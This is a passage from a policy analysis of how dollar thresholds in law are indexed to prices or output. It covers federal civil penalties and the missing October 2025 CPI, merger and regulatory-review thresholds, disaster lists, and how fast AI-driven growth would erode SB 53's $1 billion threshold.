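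Chen (2016), in *Inflation-Based Adjustments in Federal Civil Monetary Penalties*, criticized the cap, the rounding rules and the choice of index dates. In 1958, Congress set a maximum fine of $1,000 for possessing a firearm found at a baggage checkpoint. By 1996, the maximum would have needed to be $5,277 to keep up with consumer prices, but the 10% cap limited it to $1,100.

The rounding rules could then block the next increase. They applied to the increase, not to the new total, and the steps grew with the size of the fine. For fines of up to $1,000 (and above $100), agencies rounded the increase to the nearest $100. For fines between $1,000 and $10,000, they rounded it to the nearest $1,000, so anything under $500 became zero. A fine that had just risen to $1,100 therefore needed a further increase of:

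$500 / $1,100 = 45%

At 2.5% inflation, prices take more than 15 years to rise that much.

The index dates caused a further loss. Agencies compared the index for June of the year before the adjustment with the index for June of the year in which the fine had last changed. An agency that adjusted a fine in 2000 and 2004 would have compared June 2003 with June 2000, counting only three years of inflation over a four-year gap. Its 2008 adjustment would have started from June 2004, leaving out inflation from June 2003 to June 2004. At 2.5% annual inflation, prices rise by 10.4% in four years, but the fine would have risen by only 7.7%. An agency that adjusted every year would have compared each June index with itself and never raised its fines.

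### The 2015 catch-up and the October formula

*Public Law 114-74* (2015) replaced most of these rules. For the catch-up adjustment, agencies started from the amount Congress had last set and added all inflation from that year to October 2015. The increase could not exceed 150% of the fine in force when the law passed. Greenfield (2016) noted in *Civil Fines Jump Across Agencies Under Inflation Adjustment Act* that some fines more than doubled and that the Congressional Budget Office expected the law to bring in $1.3 billion over ten years.

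The 150% limit on increases still kept the oldest fines from catching up with inflation. A maximum fine of $1,100 could rise only to $2,750, about half of the $5,277 that inflation would already have justified in 1996.

After the catch-up, agencies had to adjust their fines by January 15 every year, without asking for public comment, and round to the nearest dollar:

New fine = old fine × (CPI-U for the latest October / CPI-U for the October before)

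The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, publishes this ratio as a multiplier for all agencies. The 2025 multiplier, based on October 2024, was 1.02598. In its Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), HHS used it to update a maximum fine for drug makers over violations involving drug samples:

$127,983 × 1.02598 = $131,308

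The 2015 formula ended the losses from rounding and from the June dates, but it also removed a safeguard. Under the 1990 formula, an adjustment after a missed year would have included most of the missed inflation, because the calculation started from the year of the last change. The 2015 formula always covers exactly one year, so a later adjustment leaves out the missed inflation.

### The missing month

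The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no consumer prices from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not funded the government, according to its *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*. The bureau never published an overall CPI-U for October.

OMB was due to issue the 2026 multiplier by December 15, 2025. On April 17, 2026, OMB director Vought (2026) told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* that there would be no multiplier and that they should keep using the 2025 amounts. Vought reasoned that OMB had no authority to use another method because the law requires data from the previous October and provides no alternative if those data don't exist. He added that using another method would expose the new amounts to disruptive lawsuits.

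Agencies still had to publish notices that their penalty amounts had not changed. The Labor Department did so in the Federal Register (2026) on May 27, and HHS followed on October 21. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) observed that HHS's maximum fines had shrunk in real terms.

The cancelled increase would have been modest. At November 2025's inflation rate of 2.7%, it would have added about $3,500 to the $131,308 fine.

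### Whether OMB read the law correctly

Professional commentary mostly repeated OMB's conclusion. The law firm Baker McKenzie agreed in *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* that a multiplier had no statutory basis. There is still a reasonable case against OMB's reading.

Congress said agencies "shall" adjust fines every year, and its stated purpose was to maintain deterrence. Close substitutes for an October index were also available. The Bureau had published indexes for September and November, so anyone could have estimated a value between them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Inflation Nowcasting Model* explains that the bank calculated an October price level for its own forecasts.

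The government had also been flexible about dates before. The 2015 law requires the index for the October "preceding the date of the adjustment". HHS made its 2025 adjustment on January 28, 2026, but used the multiplier based on October 2024. A strict reading would have ruled that out too, because the preceding October was October 2025.

OMB still has the better reading. The law defines the index as the one "published by the Department of Labor", which excludes the Cleveland estimate, and an average of September and November is not an index for October. HHS had used an official figure for the wrong date, but a 2026 multiplier would have required OMB to choose a figure that nobody had published. The word "shall" makes the formula mandatory, but it doesn't provide a replacement for the missing October figure.

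The argument about lawsuits is weaker. A company could object to a fine above the old maximum, but it would have little reason to challenge the adjustment if its fine was well below that. The risk was mainly in the most serious cases. But companies have the most money at stake in those cases, and OMB would have taken the risk for an increase of less than 3%.

### A late adjustment and a cancelled one

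When HHS raised its fines in January 2026, it was making the 2025 adjustment a year late. GAO's *Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) found that all 49 agencies had calculated the 2025 increase correctly, but HHS had not published the new amounts for its 340 fines by the end of 2025. The Justice Department also published its 2025 amounts late, in July, according to the Federal Register (2025).

HHS often adjusts its penalties late, and its 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023 adjustments all came out in October or November. A delay has only a temporary effect, because the agency eventually applies the multiplier and then applies the next one to the adjusted amount. The higher maximum also covers earlier violations, back to November 2015, if the agency imposes the fine after the increase, so only companies fined during the delay benefit from the old amount.

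A cancelled adjustment has no multiplier to apply later. Every future fine will be lower unless a later adjustment includes the missing inflation.

### Why the lost year does not come back

For an adjustment in January 2027, the 2015 law requires agencies to compare the consumer price index for October 2026 with the index for the October "1 year before", and the October 2025 figure is missing. By OMB's reasoning, agencies can't make the 2027 adjustment either.

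The formula will work again in January 2028, when agencies can compare October 2027 with October 2026. That adjustment will cover one year of inflation and leave out everything between October 2024 and October 2026. The Bureau's figure of 22.0% for the five years to October 2026, divided by the multipliers for the first three of those years, gives the amount left out:

1.220 / (1.07745 × 1.03241 × 1.02598) = 1.069

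Prices rose by about 6.9% in those two years. Unless Congress intervenes or OMB changes its reading, every fine under the formula will permanently be about 6.5% (1 − 1/1.069) lower than it would have been with an unbroken index.

OMB's guidance for 2027 is due on December 15, 2026. *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, by the data company Verisk, notes that the 2026 memo did not indicate when the next adjustment would come. The Labor Department has promised a "thorough review" of its fines in 2027. The Social Security Administration's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) keeps the 2025 amounts only through January 14, 2027, which suggests the agency expects new amounts the next day.

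The table shows what three possible decisions would do to the $131,308 fine.

| Decision for January 2027 | New maximum | Inflation since October 2024 left out |
|---|---|---|
| OMB cancels the adjustment again | $131,308 | 6.9% |
| OMB accepts an estimate for October 2025 | About $136,700 | About 2.7% |
| Congress allows a comparison with October 2024 | About $140,400 | None |

Even if OMB reversed its view and accepted an estimate, the adjustment would recover only the second year's inflation. Recovering both years' inflation would require a 24-month comparison, which the words "1 year before" don't allow.

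### How other formulas coped

Social Security benefits also depend on consumer prices, but the formula doesn't use October prices. The Bureau had collected September prices before the shutdown began, and published the September index on October 24 so that the Social Security Administration could calculate the 2026 increase, as Chiacu reported for Reuters. A shutdown a month earlier could have stopped the collection of September prices. The 2027 increase, which Rowe (2026) covered in *Social Security gets 3.6% cost-of-living adjustment for 2027*, went ahead as usual.

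Income tax brackets depend less on any single month because they follow a 12-month average, from September to August, of a related consumer price index. The period for the 2027 brackets included October 2025, but the IRS (2026) still announced new amounts for almost 70 tax provisions on November 5. If prices rose steadily by 3% a year, leaving October out of that average would raise it by only about 0.1%.

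PHMSA's gas threshold and DOT's value of a statistical life would both catch up after a skipped year, because each formula covers more than one year of inflation.

The Treasury has an explicit fallback for its inflation-protected bonds, whose payments rise with the CPI-U. If the Bureau has not reported a month's index by the end of the following month, Treasury regulations supply a substitute:

Missing index = last month's index × (last month's index / index a year before that)^(1/12)

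This estimate assumes that prices kept rising at the average pace of the last 12 months with data. The regulations also let the Treasury choose a replacement if the Bureau stops publishing the index. The estimate may be slightly wrong, but investors know in advance how the Treasury will make it. A similar sentence in the 2015 law would have given OMB the authority it lacked.

### What the gap would have meant for SB 1047

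If Newsom had signed SB 1047, its first inflation adjustment would have been due on January 1, 2026, and would have used California prices for 2025. The state calculates its index from the Bureau's figures for large metropolitan areas, so the shutdown also left California without October prices.

SB 1047's adjustment clause would probably still have worked, because it used the change over a calendar year rather than October's figure alone. California normally publishes its index for every second month, including October. If the state had averaged the other five figures during steady 3% inflation, the result would have been about 0.15% too low, or $750,000 on a $500 million threshold. The next year's adjustment would have reversed the error because it would have started from the same low average.

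The clause had no fallback, however. If the Department of Industrial Relations had decided not to publish an annual figure for 2025, or if the state had discontinued its index, companies and courts would have faced the same question as OMB, with no one responsible for answering it. The $500 million would then have stayed fixed until the legislature acted.

A clause for SB 53 could avoid permanent losses by always calculating from the original amount:

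New threshold = $1 billion × (latest published index / starting index)

If a year's figure were missing, the threshold would stay the same for that year and catch up in the next. If the starting index were missing, every later adjustment would fail. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, so a clause that started from the first full month after enactment would have needed the missing index for October 2025. Writing the starting index into the law as a number would prevent this.

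## Merger review and review of federal rules: thresholds tied to output, to prices, or fixed

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait before completing it. For two decades, the law has adjusted its dollar thresholds using an index of output rather than prices. It calculates each adjustment from the original amounts, so a missed year would not affect later thresholds. The minimum size was $50 million in 2001 and is $133.9 million in 2026. If it had followed consumer prices, it would be about $87 million.

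The White House and Congress have been less consistent about the thresholds for reviewing new federal rules. Three tests written between 1993 and 1996 began at $100 million. One has risen to $193 million, and the other two are still at $100 million.

### How the merger threshold follows output

An amendment that took effect in February 2001 set the $50 million minimum and tied it to gross national product (GNP). GNP is the dollar value of what a country's residents and companies produce, including abroad. For the United States it is almost the same as GDP, which counts production within the country's borders. The law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), compares each fiscal year's GNP with that of the year ending September 30, 2003:

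New threshold = original amount × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal 2003)

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) lists the adjusted thresholds. An original amount of $1 billion is now $2.678 billion, and the same multiplier of 2.678 raises the original $50 million minimum to $133.9 million.

The CPI-U averaged 183.1 in fiscal 2003 and 320.0 in fiscal 2025. Indexing the same $50 million to consumer prices would have given:

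$50 million × (320.0 / 183.1) = $87.4 million

| Year | Actual threshold (GNP) | With CPI-U from the same base |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $50.0 million | $50.0 million |
| 2022 | $101.0 million | $72.8 million |
| 2025 | $126.4 million | $85.1 million |
| 2026 | $133.9 million | $87.4 million |

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calculated that the latest increase was 5.9%. The price index would have produced an increase of 2.7%. Over the whole period, output rose 53% relative to consumer prices (2.678 / 1.748 = 1.53), or about 2% a year.

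The gap between thresholds tied to output and those tied to prices widens with time. The merger law borrowed its formula from section 8 of the Clayton Act, which restricts people from serving on the boards of two competing companies. Since 1990, that section has adjusted its $10 million company-size threshold for GNP growth from fiscal 1989 onward. The threshold is now $54.4 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *2026 HSR Merger Notification Thresholds & Fees Announced* (2026). If it had followed consumer prices instead, it would be about $26 million.

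The merger formula has a smaller version of the flaw in FEMA's indicator. The $50 million threshold took effect in early 2001, but the base year for adjusting it ended in September 2003, so the threshold permanently leaves out the growth in between.

### What an output index keeps constant

Indexing a threshold to prices preserves its purchasing power, while indexing it to output preserves its size relative to the economy and so, roughly, the share of economic activity that the law reaches. The merger minimum was about $4.40 for every $1 million of yearly output in 2003 and is about the same now.

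Suppose a company was worth $45 million in 2003 and grew as fast as the economy. In 2026 it would be worth about $120 million. A buyer would not have had to report the purchase in 2003 and still wouldn't today. If the threshold had been indexed to prices, it would be $87 million, and the buyer would now have to report the purchase even though the company is no larger relative to the economy. If most companies grew at this pace, a price index would bring a growing share of all mergers under the law.

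This makes sense for a law meant to pick out the larger deals for agencies with limited staff. The law's other dollar amounts follow the same index. A deal worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, for example, is reportable only if one party has at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the parties' size doesn't matter. These amounts have kept the same proportions since 2001.

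However, tying thresholds to output can't guarantee a steady workload, because the number of large mergers also depends on share prices and borrowing costs. In 2021 the FTC's commissioners told Congress that record numbers of mergers were putting heavy stress on the agency, although its thresholds had been tied to GNP for years.

There is also a case for a price index in merger law. Suppose the only two hospitals in a town merge in a deal worth $110 million. That is about $63 million in 2003 prices, which was above the $50 million minimum at the time. The merger might harm patients as much now as it would have then, since their choice of hospitals doesn't depend on the size of the national economy. But the deal is below today's threshold, so the hospitals don't have to notify anyone. An output index therefore gradually exempts deals that the original threshold would have covered.

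The threshold can also fall, because the U.S. Code formula that merger law borrowed requires the FTC to increase "(or decrease)" the amounts with GNP. If GNP fell by 2% in a recession, the minimum would drop from $133.9 million to about $131.2 million, and companies would have to report slightly smaller deals. A threshold tied to consumer prices would normally keep rising, because those prices seldom fall over a full year.

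### Why merger law uses two indexes

Companies that notify the government of a merger pay a fee that depends on the size of the deal. Until 2022, the boundaries between fee levels were adjusted for changes in GNP, but the Congressional Budget Office noted that the fees themselves stayed the same from year to year.

This combination made some fees fall even in nominal terms. In 2001, a $150 million deal was in the middle tier, which began at $100 million, and cost $125,000 to file. By 2022, the middle tier began at $202 million, according to Hall Render's *Significant Changes to Current Filing Fees Required by Hart-Scott-Rodino Act* (2023), so a $150 million deal was in the lowest tier and cost $45,000. Indexing one amount in a law while leaving a related amount fixed can have a larger effect than indexing neither.

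In December 2022 Congress replaced the three tiers with six. The tiers still follow GNP, but the fees now follow consumer prices, both measured from September 2022. The 2026 amounts show how far the two indexes moved apart in three years:

| | Original amount | 2026 amount | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal size at which the top fee begins (GNP) | $5 billion | $5.869 billion | 17.4% |
| Top fee (consumer prices) | $2.25 million | $2.46 million | 9.3% |

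For the smallest deal in the top tier, the fee has fallen from 0.045% of the deal's value to 0.042%. That percentage will keep falling if output keeps growing faster than prices.

*Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2021* (2022), the House Judiciary Committee's report on an earlier version of the fee changes, says the committee wanted higher fees because they had not risen since 2001 and larger mergers generally take more work to review. A former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had testified that the division's resources fell by about 30% in real terms over a decade. The committee did not explain why the fees should follow consumer prices when the tiers followed GNP.

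One plausible reason is that the tiers sort deals by their relative size, while the fees help pay for staff, experts and lawsuits, so the purchasing power of the fees matters more. An earnings index might suit the fees even better, because the agencies spend much of their money on salaries.

The law's two indexes have confused even specialists. Morrison Foerster told clients that both the fees and the tiers follow consumer prices, and Hall Render said the yearly changes in the size thresholds are based on inflation. Both descriptions are wrong, but a company that looks up the final amounts published by the FTC will still pay the right fee.

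The fee formula avoids two of the problems with federal civil penalties. It uses the year ending in September, so the missing October 2025 index did not stop the FTC from raising fees in 2026. It also rounds the new fee to the nearest $5,000, whereas the 1996 penalty formula rounded the increase. Rounding can still distort a small fee for a while. Consumer prices rose by about 9.4% from September 2022 to September 2025, which would have raised the lowest fee from $30,000 to about $32,800, but rounding raised it to $35,000. The distortion doesn't build up, because each year's calculation starts again from $30,000.

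### Three tests that began at $100 million

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review*, has governed the review of new federal rules since 1993. Agencies must send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget. A rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more also needs a fuller analysis of its costs and benefits. The order has no provision for adjusting that amount.

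The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 has a narrower test, which applies to rules that may force state, local and tribal governments together, or the private sector, to spend at least $100 million in any one year. The Department of Transportation's *Threshold of Significant Regulatory Actions Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* explains that the agency issuing such a rule must prepare a written statement of its costs, benefits and effects on budgets.

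The act's text in the U.S. Code requires the $100 million to be "adjusted annually for inflation", without naming an index there. Kearsley, in the HHS paper that also updates the value of a statistical life, uses the GDP deflator:

$100 million × (128.974 / 66.939) = $193 million

The first index value is for 2025 and the second for 1995. The CPI-U would have given a threshold of about $211 million. A rule that costs companies $200 million a year therefore needs a statement under HHS's calculation, but wouldn't if the department used consumer prices, as it does for the value of a statistical life. Naming the index in the law would have settled which one to use.

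The third test comes from the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which sets out how Congress can overturn new rules. The Act classifies a rule as "major" if it has an annual effect of $100 million or more, a fixed amount.

The table compares each test's current amount with what that amount would have been in 2025 if it had followed consumer prices or nominal GDP from the start.

| Test | Current amount | With consumer prices | With nominal GDP |
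|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | $100 million | $223 million | About $450 million |
| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (1995) | $193 million | $211 million | About $400 million |
| Congressional Review Act (1996) | $100 million | $205 million | About $380 million |

Today, a rule that costs companies $150 million a year meets the first and third tests but not the second. The same rule would have met all three when Congress passed the Congressional Review Act.

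### The GDP index that never ran

In April 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14094, the White House's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* (2023), raised the amount in Executive Order 12866 to $200 million. It also told OIRA's administrator to adjust the figure every three years for changes in GDP. Revesz (2023), in *Implementation of Modernizing Regulatory Review Executive Order*, set out the formula for agencies:

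New threshold = $200 million × (GDP in the year before the update / GDP in 2022)

Revesz, who headed OIRA, said the formula covered both real growth and inflation. The aim was to let OIRA and the agencies focus their analysis on the most important rules. That is a good reason to tie the threshold to output, because a rule of a given kind tends to affect more business as the economy grows.

Revesz also clarified that at least one of a rule's benefits, costs or transfers of money had to reach $200 million on its own, so a rule with $120 million in benefits and $120 million in costs did not meet the test. The amounts were gross, so a rule with $250 million in benefits and $100 million in costs qualified, although its net benefit was $150 million. The test also applied to repeals of existing rules.

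Doubling the threshold almost exactly offset inflation since 1993. Consumer prices rose 103% from 1993 to 2022, which would have raised $100 million to $203 million. Nominal GDP grew to about 3.8 times its 1993 level, so adjusting for output would have required a threshold of about $380 million. The order tied future adjustments to output but did not account for the previous three decades of real growth. Revesz did not explain how the White House had arrived at $200 million.

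OIRA was due to announce the first adjustment by June 1, 2026. Based on the FTC's fee tiers, GNP grew by 17.4% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, so the new amount would have been about $235 million. But President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 revoked actions and gave no specific reason for ending the GDP adjustment.

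The threshold went back to $100 million, which in 2025 had the purchasing power of about $45 million in 1993. As a share of the economy, it was equivalent to about $22 million in 1993. The change gave the White House fuller analyses of more rules, including rules that remove regulations.

It is hard to tell how many more rules the lower threshold covers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Economically significant rules* counts 243 planned or recently completed rules that meet the restored $100 million test, compared with 222 that met the $200 million test in Biden's final year. Under the rule of thumb from the earlier cases, halving the threshold should about double the count. But the two administrations were writing different rules, and many of the 243 remove regulations, so comparing the counts doesn't isolate the effect of the lower threshold.

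## What rapid AI-driven growth would do to a billion-dollar threshold

A list of US weather disasters uses the same threshold as SB 53, $1 billion in damage, and its compilers adjust past losses for consumer prices. That adjustment leaves out real growth, so the list still includes progressively smaller disasters relative to the economy. After four decades of growth at ordinary rates, researchers disagree about what the list measures. At the fastest growth rates that some AI forecasters expect, the threshold would shrink by the same amount relative to the economy in about five years.

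### A disaster list that follows prices and ignores growth

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) started its list of billion-dollar disasters in the late 1990s and at first counted losses in the dollars of the year they happened. *Scientific integrity and U.S. "Billion Dollar Disasters"* (Pielke, 2024) reports that critics called this misleading and that NOAA began converting past losses into current dollars in 2011. NOAA retired the list in May 2025, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes", according to FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*. Climate Central, a nonprofit, took over the list that July and kept the method and the lead scientist, Adam Smith.

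Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* counts 453 disasters from 1980 to September 2026, which cost more than $3.2 trillion in total. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters in 2025* (2026) lists 23 for that year, behind only 2023 (28) and 2024 (27). Deaths and injuries don't qualify a disaster for the list, and its losses exclude the value of a statistical life (VSL), so the 276 deaths in the 2025 disasters added nothing to the total.

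Climate Central attributes the rising count of billion-dollar disasters partly to changes in some kinds of extreme weather and partly to growth in the property that storms can destroy. The economist Jay Zagorsky estimated the effect of that growth in 2017, according to Fox Business' *Calculation Captures Economic Growth's Role in 'Billion-Dollar Disasters'*. He kept NOAA's inflation adjustment and also scaled the threshold by the country's stock of homes, bridges, factories and other fixed assets. By that measure, a storm in 2007 had to cause $2.1 billion in damage to match a $1 billion storm in 1980, an increase of about 2.8% a year.

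The article gives the example of a storm that destroys a tenth of the houses in an area where each house is worth $1 million, adjusted for inflation. The loss is $1 billion if the area has 10,000 houses and $2 billion if it has 20,000.

Pielke, a political scientist, argued that a count adjusted only for prices can't show whether the weather is getting worse. NOAA put Hurricane Andrew's damage in 1992 at $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars, while an estimate that also allowed for growth in population and wealth came to $119.9 billion. Smith and a coauthor acknowledged in 2013 that the upward trend in billion-dollar disasters shrinks greatly after such an adjustment. Pielke also found that the number of disasters costing $1 billion to $2 billion was fairly steady until 2007 and then rose sharply, which suggests that NOAA changed its accounting.

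Revkin published NOAA's full reply in *NOAA responds to peer reviewed critique*. The agency said it was working to include data on how exposure and vulnerability were changing. Smith added that Pielke had misunderstood several things and that NOAA would clear them up later.

Pielke had also calculated that the average loss per listed disaster fell by about 80% relative to GDP after 1980. *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Fix, 2025) argues that the threshold itself produces this decline. Suppose three storms hit every year and cost 0.005%, 0.02% and 0.1% of GDP. With a threshold of 0.01% of GDP, the list has two storms with an average loss of 0.06%. If growth lowers the threshold to 0.004% of GDP, the list has three storms with an average loss of about 0.042%. The count has risen by half and the average has fallen by 30%, although the storms are the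 same.

Fix then counted only disasters that cost more than 0.008% of GDP, about $2.4 billion in 2025. The average loss no longer showed a trend, but the number of disasters still rose. Total losses rose slightly relative to GDP, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

Fix is right about the average, and Pielke himself attributed part of the decline to the growing number of small disasters. But the published count does overstate any change in the weather, as Pielke argues. Economic growth can't explain all of the increase, because the count still rises when the threshold is tied to GDP. The rest could come from climate change, changes in NOAA's accounting or, as Fix suggests, house prices that have risen faster than incomes.

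Insurance data also point to growth as the largest cause. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) attributes more than 80% of the worldwide rise in insured weather losses to growth in exposure, meaning the value of the property at risk. The share varies by hazard, and losses from North American wildfires have grown twice as fast as exposure.

SB 1047's price-indexed threshold would have drifted in the same way. Fix also had to drop the early years from his analysis because the list had no records of disasters below $1 billion, some of which would have passed his test. Similarly, if California collects reports only on AI incidents above its threshold, nobody will be able to recalculate the early counts with a different threshold.

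### Insurers raise the dollar amounts and keep the death count

Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a company that insures other insurers, keeps a worldwide disaster list called sigma. An event qualifies if it meets any one of several thresholds, some measured in dollars and others in numbers of people. *An Analytical Review of Selected Data Sets on Natural Disasters and Impacts* (Tschoegl, Below and Guha-Sapir, 2006) records the thresholds in use at that time.

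| Trigger | 2006 review | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Total economic loss | $70 million | $136.3 million |
| Insured loss (other than shipping and aviation) | $35 million | $68.1 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 | 20 |
| Injured | 50 | 50 |
| Homeless | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The total loss treated as equivalent to one death rose from $3.5 million to $6.8 million. Consumer prices rose by about 60% between 2006 and 2025, so the dollar triggers appear to have risen somewhat faster than inflation, although the 2006 amounts may have been rounded or a few years old. Either way, Swiss Re has kept inflation from eroding the relation between lives and dollars, which SB 53 doesn't do.

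EM-DAT, a disaster database run by a Belgian university, avoids the problem by having no dollar trigger. An event qualifies if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to a state of emergency or a call for international help. That works for floods and earthquakes, which rarely destroy much without affecting people nearby. But an AI law with such a rule could fail to cover a theft of billions of dollars from a few companies.

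### Growth forecasts from 1.8% a year to 30%

Official forecasters expect AI to make little difference to growth over the next decade. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects real growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.8% a year from then to 2036 (*By the Numbers*, 2026). In its main report, CBO (2026) expects wider use of generative AI to raise productivity while an aging population holds back the labor supply. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* puts the AI boost in that forecast at 0.1 percentage points a year, and notes that the administration expects growth of 3.0%. CBO forecasts that consumer price inflation will average 2.3% a year over the decade (House Budget Committee, 2026), so 2.5% remains a reasonable assumption.

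The economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is even lower. He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel started from tasks that GPT-4 could perform and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. Newer models can do far more than GPT-4, so Acemoglu's figure looks too low today. But he is still right that a capable system adds nothing to output until companies use it for valuable work.

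*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year. The survey also included a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

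Economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their median forecast for growth if it happened was 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050. AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. The economists' reasons for expecting modest growth overall included slow adoption, an aging population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies.

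Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress in AI since the survey therefore makes the rapid scenario more likely, but how much growth that scenario would bring remains uncertain.

AI might make an economy grow much faster because machines can be added more quickly than workers. If AI could do nearly all human work, including research, companies could spend their profits on more computers, which would act as extra workers and researchers. Their output and discoveries would then pay for still more computers. Trammell and Korinek, in a review that Karger and colleagues summarize, describe models in which this feedback keeps raising the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labor arrives,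 but acknowledged that regulation, physical limits or problems in controlling AI could prevent it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further, suggesting that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses this figure for its "intelligence explosion" scenario. It also includes a scenario based on Acemoglu, in which world output grows by 2.19% a year instead of 2.07%.

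The main objection is that the slowest step limits the whole process. Suppose a power plant takes ten months to complete, nine for design and permits and one for construction. If AI reduced the nine months to nothing, a company could complete plants ten times as fast, but further improvements in AI design wouldn't help until construction also sped up. Advocates answer that capable robots would remove such bottlenecks too, so the disagreement is partly about how many tasks will be hard to automate and for how long.

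Epoch AI, a research institute, built a model called *GATE* (2025) to explore these questions. It links the computing power spent on AI to the share of tasks AI can automate, and automation to investment and growth, with a cost for expanding investment quickly. Users set the assumptions, so GATE is more useful for seeing which assumptions lead to fast growth than for predicting a growth rate. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Davidson's finding, from the same year, that the conditions for explosive growth through automated AI research are demanding.

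No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year, which is a good reason to give that rate a low probability for the next decade. But the historical record doesn't rule it out, because AI might take over research, which no earlier technology could do.

### Ten years of growth at different speeds

The table shows the value of SB 53's $1 billion threshold relative to the economy at each of these growth rates, assuming inflation of 2.5% a year. The 10% rate is illustrative and falls between the survey answers and the explosive forecasts. The 18% rate comes from a model by the economist Anton Korinek, in which productivity growth could exceed that rate.

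| Real growth per year | Source of the rate | Relative value after ten years | Amount needed to keep pace | Years for the relative value to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | CBO baseline | $654 million | $1.53 billion | 16.3 |
| 2.5% | Median in the survey | $610 million | $1.64 billion | 14.0 |
| 3.5% | Economists for 2050, with rapid AI | $554 million | $1.81 billion | 11.7 |
| 5.3% | AI experts for 2050, with rapid AI | $466 million | $2.15 billion | 9.1 |
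| 10% | Illustration | $301 million | $3.32 billion | 5.8 |
| 18% | Korinek | $149 million | $6.70 billion | 3.6 |
| 30% | Aschenbrenner | $57 million | $17.6 billion | 2.4 |

Within the range of growth that most economists consider likely, AI lowers the threshold's relative value less than inflation does. Moving from CBO's baseline to the economists' rapid scenario lowers that value by another $100 million, while inflation alone lowers it by $219 million. At 10% growth and above, real growth causes most of the decline.

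CBO's debt figures imply that the United States produced about $30.4 trillion in fiscal 2025, or $1 billion every 17 minutes. Producing $1 billion would take five minutes after ten years of 10% growth, and about one minute after ten years of 30% growth. In the 30% case, SB 53's revenue test of $500 million would be comparable to $28 million today, and its maximum fine of $1 million would be comparable to $57,000.

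These figures measure the threshold against output, but the damage from a given kind of attack may not grow as fast as output. An economy growing by 30% a year would have to build data centers, factories and power plants quickly, so there would be far more to destroy. But AI could also make some property cheaper to replace, and richer societies can afford better protection. Pielke points out that US losses from hurricanes, floods and tornadoes have fallen relative to GDP over the long run. The $57 million figure holds only if damage keeps pace with output. If damage grows more slowly, what the law covers could change less than that figure implies.

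The number of incidents above the threshold would probably grow more slowly than the economy. In GAO's study of disaster aid, raising the threshold by 53% would have excluded 25% of declared disasters. If AI incidents followed the same pattern and damage grew with output, the number of incidents above $1 billion would slightly more than double after ten years of 10% growth. After ten years of 30% growth, it would be about seven times as high. This second estimate is a long extrapolation, since GAO did not test a threshold close to 18 times as high.

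Fast growth also makes a short delay in updating a threshold cause a large error. PHMSA's indexed threshold for gas pipelines lags prices by one to two years, which matters little at ordinary inflation. If nominal output grew by 33% a year (30% real growth plus inflation), a threshold indexed to output with the same delay would be 25% to 44% too low.

Dangerous AI could arrive without rapid economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. In that case, the dollar threshold would have shrunk only modestly relative to the economy by then.

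### When the indexes separate

At ordinary growth rates, thresholds tied to different indexes diverge slowly. The merger threshold tied to output took more than two decades to get about 50% ahead of consumer prices. Prices, wages and output could move in different directions within a few years if AI transformed the economy.

In Korinek's model of an economy where AI can do most human work, output grows very fast and wages collapse, unless the government redistributes income. Companies would pay less for labor and more for computers, energy and land, so most of the new income would go to the owners of capital. Anything AI can produce would become cheaper, but construction might become more expensive as companies competed for sites, materials and electricity.

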